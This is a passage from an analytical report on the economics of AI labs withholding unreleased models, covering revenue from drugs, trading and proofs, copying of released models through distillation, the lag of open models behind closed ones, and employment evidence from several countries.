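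The unreleased model appears only in the last row, where RFdiffusion scored 27.8% and GPT-6.2 slightly less. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this internal model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks". That is good evidence of a withheld capability, but not yet of a commercial one. OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not carry over to the real world.

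In an earlier case, OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro to improve proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, and its partner Retro Biosciences tested the model's suggestions. The Decoder reported that the model was not available to the public and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested $180 million in Retro. If Retro succeeds, some of the model's value could go to Altman rather than to OpenAI.

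#### Slow trials

Anthropic expects its muscular dystrophy treatment to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028. Any income from sales would come years after that, long after today's models are obsolete. Drugs therefore cannot replace the revenue a lab loses this year by withholding a model.

AI can shorten the early stages of drug development more easily than the trials, since patients still need time to respond to treatment. In the invented example, getting the drug approved three years sooner would raise its value from $193 million to $257 million, while doubling its chance of approval would raise its value to $386 million. So a model that picks better candidates could be worth much more than one that finds them faster. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb already uses Claude to estimate whether trials will succeed, but plans to assess Claude's effect on success rates only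 from 2027.

#### Customers who fear their supplier

An AI lab that develops drugs competes with the drugmakers that buy its models. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* suggests that Anthropic's move into drug discovery could worry these customers, and reports that Anthropic executives said the company may focus on neglected diseases that large drugmakers do not pursue. That would reduce the conflict, but treatments for such diseases usually bring in less revenue.

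Drugmakers also have to trust the lab with their secrets. Bristol Myers Squibb lets Claude analyse proprietary trial data, which would be useful to a competitor. A lab could promise not to give its own drug programmes access to customers' data, but customers would find that hard to check.

So far, the risk has not stopped large drugmakers from buying. Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). But Anthropic has no drug on the market yet, and customers may become more cautious if it starts selling one. In the invented example, a drug worth $43 million to the lab would not justify losing customers who bring in more profit than that.

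Anthropic says it joined real drug programmes to find their bottlenecks (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). If so, developing its own drugs is partly a way to improve Claude for paying drugmakers, and could be worthwhile even if the drugs never earn much.

### Financial trading

Trading fits Teece's conditions much better than drugs do. A firm can keep a trading strategy secret and learn within days or months whether it makes money. A lab could rent most of the complementary assets, including market data and connections to exchanges, though it would also need capital and people who can manage risk.

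Trading also gives a lab an unusually strong reason not to sell access. A strategy earns money by finding an asset with the wrong price, and each trade pushes that price closer to the right one. If the price moves in proportion to the amount traded, and *n* firms independently trade on the same error, then:

*total profit of all firms ÷ profit of a single firm trading alone = 4n ÷ (n + 1)²*

Two firms trading on the same strategy together make 89% of what one would make alone, and ten firms together make only 33%. A lab that sold the strategy to ten firms could therefore collect at most a third of what it could earn by trading alone, so it would do better to trade for itself or sell to a single firm.

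The evidence that any lab trades with its own models is very weak. Rumours that some do are unconfirmed, and the confirmed partnerships with financial firms are ordinary sales of access. For example, Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025, and its users included the hedge fund Bridgewater and the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. It is also unclear how large an advantage a general-purpose model would have over trading firms that have spent years building specialised ones.

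### Software that delivers finished work

A lab could build a withheld model into a product that accepts only certain tasks and returns finished work. For instance, a cybersecurity product could scan a customer's code and return a list of repairs. The customer would benefit from the model but could not direct it to attack someone else. Rivals would also see fewer of the model's outputs, which would make distillation harder.

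Labs already have more of the complementary assets they need for software than for drugs. They have engineers, sales staff and business customers, and software needs no clinical trials. But a lab that sells finished work has to understand each customer's field and may be liable for mistakes. It also needs a separate product for each kind of task, whereas customers with open access can adapt the model themselves.

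Claude Science shows what such products might look like. According to MedCity News, a researcher can ask it to screen for a promising drug compound, and it runs the analysis and returns the results by itself. Because Anthropic also sells Claude directly, the product is evidence of demand for finished work, but not of the extra value of a withheld model. In November, Mills reported on the idea of reserving the strongest models for such products, but it is still mostly a proposal.

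### Why proofs bring in little money

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of what unreleased models can do, but it is a poor source of revenue. A lab cannot patent a theorem, and once it publishes a proof, anyone can use the result for free, including its rivals. Most famous open problems also have no immediate commercial use.

The largest direct payment for proving the Riemann hypothesis is probably the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, which requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are also hard to make money from directly, because posting them made the results free to everyone.

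A lab could make more money from a mathematical result by keeping it secret than by publishing it. A new algorithm that cut Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill by 1% in the first half of 2026 would have saved it about $90 million. The lab could use the algorithm in its own data centres, so it would already have the complementary assets it needs to profit from it. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear of such a discovery, so published proofs may give a misleading picture of what AI mathematics is worth to a lab.

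#### Too few people to check the results

Someone has to show that a discovery is correct before anyone will pay for it. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day of posting them. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify the logic of a formal proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and work out what the result is useful for.

Biological designs have to be tested by experiment because biology has no equivalent of Lean. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month for Divergence Labs, which is working on a treatment for food allergies. Another partner, BigHat Biosciences, tested about 1,010 variants of its own molecules in ten weeks with an automated laboratory. At that pace, testing 35,000 designs would take more than six years. Some screening methods are much faster, but a lab with a strong model may still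 gain more from extra testing capacity than from extra designs.

### The value of publicity

Proofs and scientific results may be worth more as advertising than in prize money. They show investors that a lab has strong models in reserve, and may help it recruit researchers who want to use those models. For a lab valued at $1 trillion, news that raised its valuation by 0.1% would be worth $1 billion to shareholders, a thousand times the $1 million Clay prize.

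Anthropic uses the promise of discoveries to attract investors. Its prospectus says that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine", and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents drug discovery as part of the company's plan for growth after the share sale. A higher share price would let Anthropic buy companies such as Coefficient with fewer shares.

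An impressive proof may persuade a business to choose the lab's existing products, or instead to postpone a large contract until the stronger model goes on sale. It may also alarm regulators, who learn that the lab has powerful models outsiders cannot examine.

No published estimate isolates the effect of such announcements on a lab's valuation, hiring or sales. Markets do react to news about labs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after its third-quarter revenue figure came out. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could compare their price just before and after a scientific announcement, allowing for movements in the wider market. This would not measure the value of publicity alone, because investors would also learn from the announcement that the lab has a model it might later sell.

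## How release helps competitors catch up

In the delay formula, a lab that withholds a model keeps more of its lead if rivals can catch up only by studying the released product.

A rival that buys access to a released model can see what it does well and where it fails, and can guess its size from how fast it answers. The rival can also train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

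### Secrecy and lead time

Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) used a 1994 survey of 1,478 US manufacturing research labs to study how firms protect the profits from their inventions. Firms relied most on secrecy and lead time, the period before competitors can offer the same thing, and in most industries they put the least emphasis on patents. The survey is more than thirty years old, and the methods firms relied on may not be the ones that worked best.

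A firm that sells a machine gives up some secrecy, because buyers can take the machine apart. An AI lab can keep more of its secrets, because customers send text to the lab's computers and get text back without ever receiving the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers).

Even when a developer only rents out access to a model, a rival can use the model's answers to train another model.

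### How much distillation saves

Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that distils another lab's model avoids some of the cost of the experiments that produced it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with smaller models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each token.

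| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. A rival can therefore copy one narrow skill far more cheaply than a model's full range of abilities.

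Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but calls the evidence patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation may account for only part of the saving.

A several-fold saving would not be enough for many followers to catch up. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere, and their developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to make them reason well across many tasks.

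Competitors can buy a model's answers cheaply. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost $200,000, ignoring input. A copier pays the same price per token as any other customer, even though its purchases may cost the seller far more in later sales. In the earlier invented example, the seller would lose $144 million if copying cut the half-life of its extra profit from six months to five. To charge copiers more, the seller would first have to identify them.

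### Copying in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The developers mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths.

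Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to collect answers from its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train its own model on the answers, so the speed of collection does not show how soon it could catch up.

Anthropic relied mainly on its own records to attribute the campaigns, and other companies corroborated some of its findings. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

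The effect seems to have varied greatly between the three companies, given how much text each obtained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it obtained only about 1.2 billion. That might help with a narrow task, such as grading another model's answers, but it probably explains little of DeepSeek's overall progress.

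Other reports suggest that distillation is widespread. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. It noted that distillation is legal and common elsewhere too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models.

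#### Contract terms and technical blocks

Labs therefore rely heavily on contracts. Anthropic says the three campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. A lab can close the accounts of customers who break its terms, but by then they may already have the answers they wanted.

Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns in requests, shares warning signs with other labs and checks some kinds of customer more carefully. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. Fable 5 already redirects suspected copying attempts to a weaker model.

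These protections can inconvenience honest customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks and reduce filtering errors. *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model* (Cabili, 2026) reports that the change overrode agreements not to keep some businesses' data. A customer with confidential data might therefore choose a rival.

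### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer one measure of how fast followers catch up. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Ability | How far the best open models trailed |
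|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some open models may therefore be better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar work.

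Over a longer period, the gap between open models and the frontier has narrowed. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the gap shrank by 0.36 standard deviations between early 2024 and spring 2026, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

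The figures in the table show how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this lag from the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier. A follower four months behind that improves at half the frontier's pace will need eight months.

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue measured the catching-up time more directly in 2025. They found that open models started at about 90% of closed models' performance and usually closed the gap within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*

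All these measurements leave out withheld models. If a lab releases its models three months after finishing them, and open models trail those releases by four months, then open models trail the lab's best work by seven months.

#### Catching up in sales

Open models have earned far less revenue than their abilities might suggest. Eastwood reports that from May to September 2025, closed models processed almost 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned nearly 96% of the revenue. Their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open models.

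That may be changing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Closed labs can stay ahead commercially by moving on to harder tasks. According to the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the price of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A lab that withholds its newest model has to keep selling the older abilities that open models are making cheap.

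### When withholding does not protect a lead

Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it, but they may be able to catch up without distillation. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and May 2026, but this did little to hold back OpenAI, its closest competitor. By May, OpenAI had a restricted model that performed about as well in tests of cyberattacks. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work before Anthropic announced Mythos.

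#### Announcements as clues

A lab can also help its rivals just by announcing a result. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect: once one lab shows that something is possible, others put more effort into doing it too.

Suppose a research project would cost $100 million and be worth $400 million if it succeeded. A rival that sees a 20% chance of success expects to lose $20 million, so it does not start. If another lab's announcement raises the rival's estimate to 60%, it expects to gain $140 million and goes ahead.

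Epoch AI gives two examples of competitors catching up quickly. Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, in late 2020, and within seven months a small academic team had come close to reproducing it. The team had only limited public information because DeepMind had not yet released the system. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But o1 was already available, so rivals could study it as well as learn that it was possible. The AlphaFold 2 case is therefore better evidence that rivals can catch up without access to the product.

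A lab that publishes a proof by an unreleased model gives rivals a clue that could help them catch up, but earns nothing from selling the model. The clue may not help them much, because a proof shows what the model can do but not how the lab built it.

#### Staff and leaks

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, whether or not their employer has released its latest model. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both ways between labs with more compute and labs with less. The richest labs may gain more than they lose, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

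Even a restricted model can reach people who should not have it. Cabili reports that a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said the breach was confined to an outside supplier's systems. There is no evidence that a competitor learned anything from it, but each additional customer or supplier gives a lab another system to protect.

#### If every leading lab held back

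Followers would have fewer strong models to learn from if all the leading labs withheld their best work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed developer stopped improving its products, each would still lose about 40% of its market share in a year to open models and other alternatives. But the estimate assumes that the alternatives keep improving at the frontier's usual pace. If open models depend on copying closed ones, they would improve more slowly and take less of the market.

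Followers with little compute probably depend most on other labs' outputs, so withholding should slow them more than it slows rivals about as strong as the frontier lab. But those stronger rivals are also the most able to take the lab's best-paying customers, so withholding may work best against the competitors that currently cost it the least revenue.

#### Selling a smaller copy

A lab can sell a new model without releasing its best one. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that labs would keep their largest models internal, partly to prevent distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from them. Rivals could then copy only the weaker models.

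A lab that releases a smaller model instead of its best one might lose few customers. Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in direct comparisons, though the smaller model did considerably worse on some tests. The approach suits everyday questions better than difficult research or programming, where customers may pay a lot for a small improvement.

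### What a seller gains from its customers

Feedback from customers can help a lab improve its next model, even as rivals study the current one.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to estimate how much this learning is worth to companies that publish open models. They find that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost, and attribute the rest of its value to lessons from outside developers, which improve later models and attract more users.

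Jamison and Yu did not observe the learning directly. They assume that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, and attribute whatever short-term income does not explain to future benefits. If a company published its weights for publicity, or because it misjudged the benefits, their estimate of the value of learning would be too high. The result also applies less well to closed models, because outsiders cannot modify their weights.

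Privacy promises limit what a lab can learn. According to Cabili, Anthropic says it will not train future models on the traffic it keeps for 30 days. It can still learn from complaints, failed tasks and its own work with customers.

#### Habits that are hard to leave

Customers also learn how to use a model. They write instructions that suit it, connect it to their data and find out where it tends to fail. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model how this experience makes it cheaper to stay with the same family of models than to adapt a competitor's.

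In one model, a developer sets its price and decides how much technical information to share before a competitor arrives. If customers learn little that is specific to its product, the developer charges a high price and accepts that they will leave. If they learn a lot, it charges less at first so that they use the product more and have a stronger reason to stay. Such learning favours early release, but less so if customers can apply their experience to a competitor's product.

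Even a modest switching cost can keep a customer from leaving. If a rival's model would save a business $20,000 a month, but testing it and rewriting software would cost $200,000, the business would need ten months to recover the cost. By then, a better model might have appeared.

Many software developers can switch models much more easily. OpenRouter customers can do it by editing a single line of code. Zhang and colleagues find that a new frontier version enters an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after reaching the marketplace. These customers would give a lab much less lasting protection from competitors than businesses that have built a model into complicated internal systems.

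## Effects on jobs and wages

The main studies of AI and employment cover models that people can already use. None of them isolates how withholding a model affects jobs, so any estimate of that effect is an inference from how released models have affected employment.

A new model affects employment through a sequence of factors: what the model can do, who may use it, how many firms adopt it, which tasks it changes, and how demand for the work responds. Withholding a model leaves its abilities unchanged but restricts its use to the developer and perhaps a few approved customers.

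### From capability to jobs

Suppose a model can take over 20% of an occupation's tasks, and another 5% of all firms adopt it each month after release. If the developer releases it immediately, 60% of firms use it after a year, and it does 12% of the occupation's tasks. If the developer delays release by six months, only 30% of firms use it by the end of that year, and it does 6% of the tasks. But if firms adopt it twice as fast after the delay, it still does 12% of the tasks by the end of the year, and the change takes six months instead of twelve.

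The table extends the example to an occupation of 100,000 people, with demand for the work held constant. Each 1% of tasks the model takes over therefore replaces the work of 1,000 people.

| Release | Tasks taken over after a year | Work lost in that year | Average firm adopts in | Last firm adopts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 12% | 6,000 worker-years | Month 10 | Month 20 |
| Six-month delay, same speed | 6% | 1,500 worker-years | Month 16 | Month 26 |
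| Six-month delay, twice the speed | 12% | 3,000 worker-years | Month 11 | Month 16 |

Faster adoption makes up for most of the delay. Compared with an immediate release, the average firm adopts the model only a month later, and the last firm adopts it four months earlier.

The example also assumes that customers have no alternative. If a publicly available older model can already do 15% of the tasks, withholding the new one protects only the other 5%. Withholding it may protect almost none of the tasks if a rival sells an equally good model. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 cover some work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so they don't protect the jobs of translators or accountants.

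Demand can turn a loss of tasks into a gain in jobs. Work that takes less labour becomes cheaper, and customers may buy more of it. As Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, point out, the result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in line with the labour needed, and the AI itself costs almost nothing, then:

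*employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − share of tasks taken over)^(1 − elasticity)*

When the model takes over 12% of tasks, employment falls by 6% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 14% if it is 2. Withholding the model therefore protects jobs where customers would buy little more at a lower price, and holds back new jobs where they would buy much more.

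### Time to adjust or a sharper shock

A delay can help job seekers but hurt people who already have jobs. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 workers leave the occupation each month for ordinary reasons, such as retirement. With an immediate release, the model takes over 1,000 people's work each month. Employers can then avoid layoffs by not replacing the workers who leave, but they hire nobody new for 20 months.

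If release is delayed by six months and adoption is then twice as fast, employers hire normally during the delay. For the next ten months, the model replaces 2,000 workers a month, and employers have to lay off 1,000 of them. After 20 months the occupation has 80,000 workers either way, but the delay has led to 10,000 more hires and 10,000 layoffs.

It is unclear whether firms would adopt a new model faster if its release were delayed. They could use the time to connect older models to their systems, and might then need to change little more than the model's name. But many firms are still working out how to use the models they have. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. They conclude that the main challenge is now less adopting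 AI than using it to improve a firm's organisation and performance. If firms start that work only when a new model arrives, a delay only postpones the change.

The extra time also has to be long enough for governments and workers to use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that governments gain time by slowing job losses, through tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and through wage insurance. Wage insurance compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Neither measure requires a company to withhold a model. Amodei also notes that the US Congress can take several years to act, so a delay of a few months would rarely give it time to pass such laws, let alone give workers time to train for a new profession.

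Workers and governments can prepare only for changes they know about. If a company doesn't disclose a model, students may keep training for work the model can already do. Patel proposes that companies be required to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor, which he argues would help alert the public and governments. A company could also give some warning by publishing what a withheld model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although it is hard to tell from test scores which jobs will change.

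A long delay can also make the eventual increase in capability larger. If a company skips a release and sells the following model instead, employers may get two generations of improvement at once.

### What released models have done in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to follow a fixed group of firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

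They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

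The 19% gap may overstate the share of these jobs that AI destroyed, because some young people who would have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead. Such moves widen the gap by lowering employment in one occupation and raising it in the other. If two occupations each employ 100 people and five move from one to the other, the gap is almost 10%, although nobody is out of work.

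The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished the two uses with Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Withholding a model that helps people with their own work would deny them a tool that may make them more employable.

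Wages have changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of people they employ rather than base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, as they explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Payroll records also cover only people who have jobs, so average pay can remain stable even if young people lose a large amount of income because nobody hires them.

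#### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. Some of that gap emerged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

The gap also shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates. But language models are especially good at the written-down knowledge that formal education teaches, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

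Other findings make AI a more likely cause. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so a slump in the technology industry does not fully explain it. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. AI has probably contributed to it, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

The gap widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. If AI caused all of that widening, and withholding new models would have stopped it completely, then withholding them for six months would have made the gap about two points smaller. This rough estimate is probably too high, because firms would have kept adopting the models already on sale.

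### Evidence from other countries

French firms have also cut back on hiring young people. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from a study by the Banque de France, the central bank, and the business school HEC Paris. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations and combines a survey of how firms use AI with official records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026.

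| Permanent jobs, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hires since November 2022 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Change in departures | −23% | −6% |

Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference in hiring is 20.8 points for this age group and shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. If that is the whole fall, these occupations lost about 55,000 more hires a year than they would have if their hiring had fallen at the same rate as in the least exposed occupations.

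Fewer people are leaving their jobs too, so a fall of 75,000 hires does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. Firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The labour market has become harder to enter, but it has not clearly shrunk. Fewer departures also make it harder for firms to shrink without layoffs. In the earlier example, if departures fell by 23%, from 1,000 a month to 770, employers would have to lay off 230 people a month even after an immediate release.

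Norway had the highest use of generative AI at work in Europe in 2025, at 35% of workers against an EU average of 15%, so if widespread use were enough to shut young people out of work, the effect should have been visible there. Researchers there used three methods to compare young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI became widely available. They found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

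Canadian studies also offer little evidence that AI has reduced employment. Statistics Canada's *Tendances de l’emploi au Canada à l’ère de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2026) reports that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at every level of AI exposure, although the number of programmers under 30 was flat. A second Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

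Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But it also reports that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields, while employment of older workers is rising.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes in a policy brief that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so part of the decline may have had another cause.

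The Yale Budget Lab's tracker compares how quickly the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with its pace in earlier periods of technological change. Patel links to it when arguing that AI has not yet begun to do white-collar jobs from start to finish. The tracker can miss a fall in hiring that affects only one age group, so it does not contradict the American and French results.

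DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concluded in June 2026 that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues score exposure to AI partly from ratings made at the time of GPT-4, a much older model, and partly from what the public asks Claude to do. Neither measure covers work that only an unreleased model can do, which makes the effects of withheld models even harder to study.

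### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

Italy was a rare case of people losing access to a model. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) examined how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. It compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Online searches and traffic data showed more use of tools that hide a user's location, so many people probably got round the ban.

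Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier result may therefore have overstated how much programmers in general depended on the tool.

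Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than those of less exposed firms. Four weeks of lost productivity cannot explain this difference, because a firm worth 20 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value if it lost a month's profit. Investors may have expected the restrictions to last, or other news may have affected the same firms.

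Neither group of researchers measured employment, and few employers would change their hiring plans over four weeks, or over the 18-day interruption to Fable 5 in June 2026. A ban also probably disrupts people more than withholding does, because it takes away a tool they have already built into their work. But Italians could still reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country, which would not work for a model that is not on sale anywhere.

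### Job losses without a release

A withheld model can affect employment even if no outside firm ever adopts it.

The developer itself may hire fewer people. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents already work more hours than the staff. But a company that gets more from each researcher may also want more researchers, and the number of jobs involved is small either way. If a developer hired 1,000 people in a year instead of 2,000 (hypothetical figures), the difference would be about 1/75 of the yearly fall in hiring of young people in France's most exposed occupations.

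Products that a developer makes with a withheld model could affect many more jobs. Suppose a developer sells finished translations at a price no agency can match. Translators at the agencies could lose work as customers switch to the developer, and the agencies could not buy the model to make their translators more productive. This change could happen faster than if thousands of firms had to learn to use the model.

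#### Hiring in anticipation of AI

Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. The French firms in the central bank's survey expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years and to bring larger productivity gains.

Hiring a new graduate is an investment that pays off over several years. Suppose that training one costs a firm $40,000, after which the graduate brings in $20,000 a year more than they cost, for four years. The firm gains $40,000 overall. Now suppose the firm thinks that AI may take over the job after the first year. If it puts the chance at 50%, it still expects to get back $50,000 for its $40,000. If it puts the chance at 80%, it expects only $32,000 and does not hire. It stops hiring once it puts the chance above two in three.

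When a company publishes impressive results from a model it does not sell, employers may hire fewer people before any customer has become more productive. Workers would then bear some of the harm of automation without consumers getting cheaper goods or services.

Anticipation of AI could affect permanent jobs most, because they are harder for employers to end. The French figures cover only permanent contracts, and some employers may have offered temporary ones instead while they waited to see what AI could do. The fall in departures would also fit with nervous workers staying in their jobs, but a weak economy has the same effect.

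No estimate separates hiring lost to expected AI from hiring lost to AI that firms already use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the problems in studies that compare firms with and without AI. A firm that plans to adopt AI may cut hiring before it does, which makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike. Economists could look for this effect by checking whether job advertisements fall after a company announces a model it is not selling, especially in occupations the model could affect.

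### Job losses as a reason to withhold

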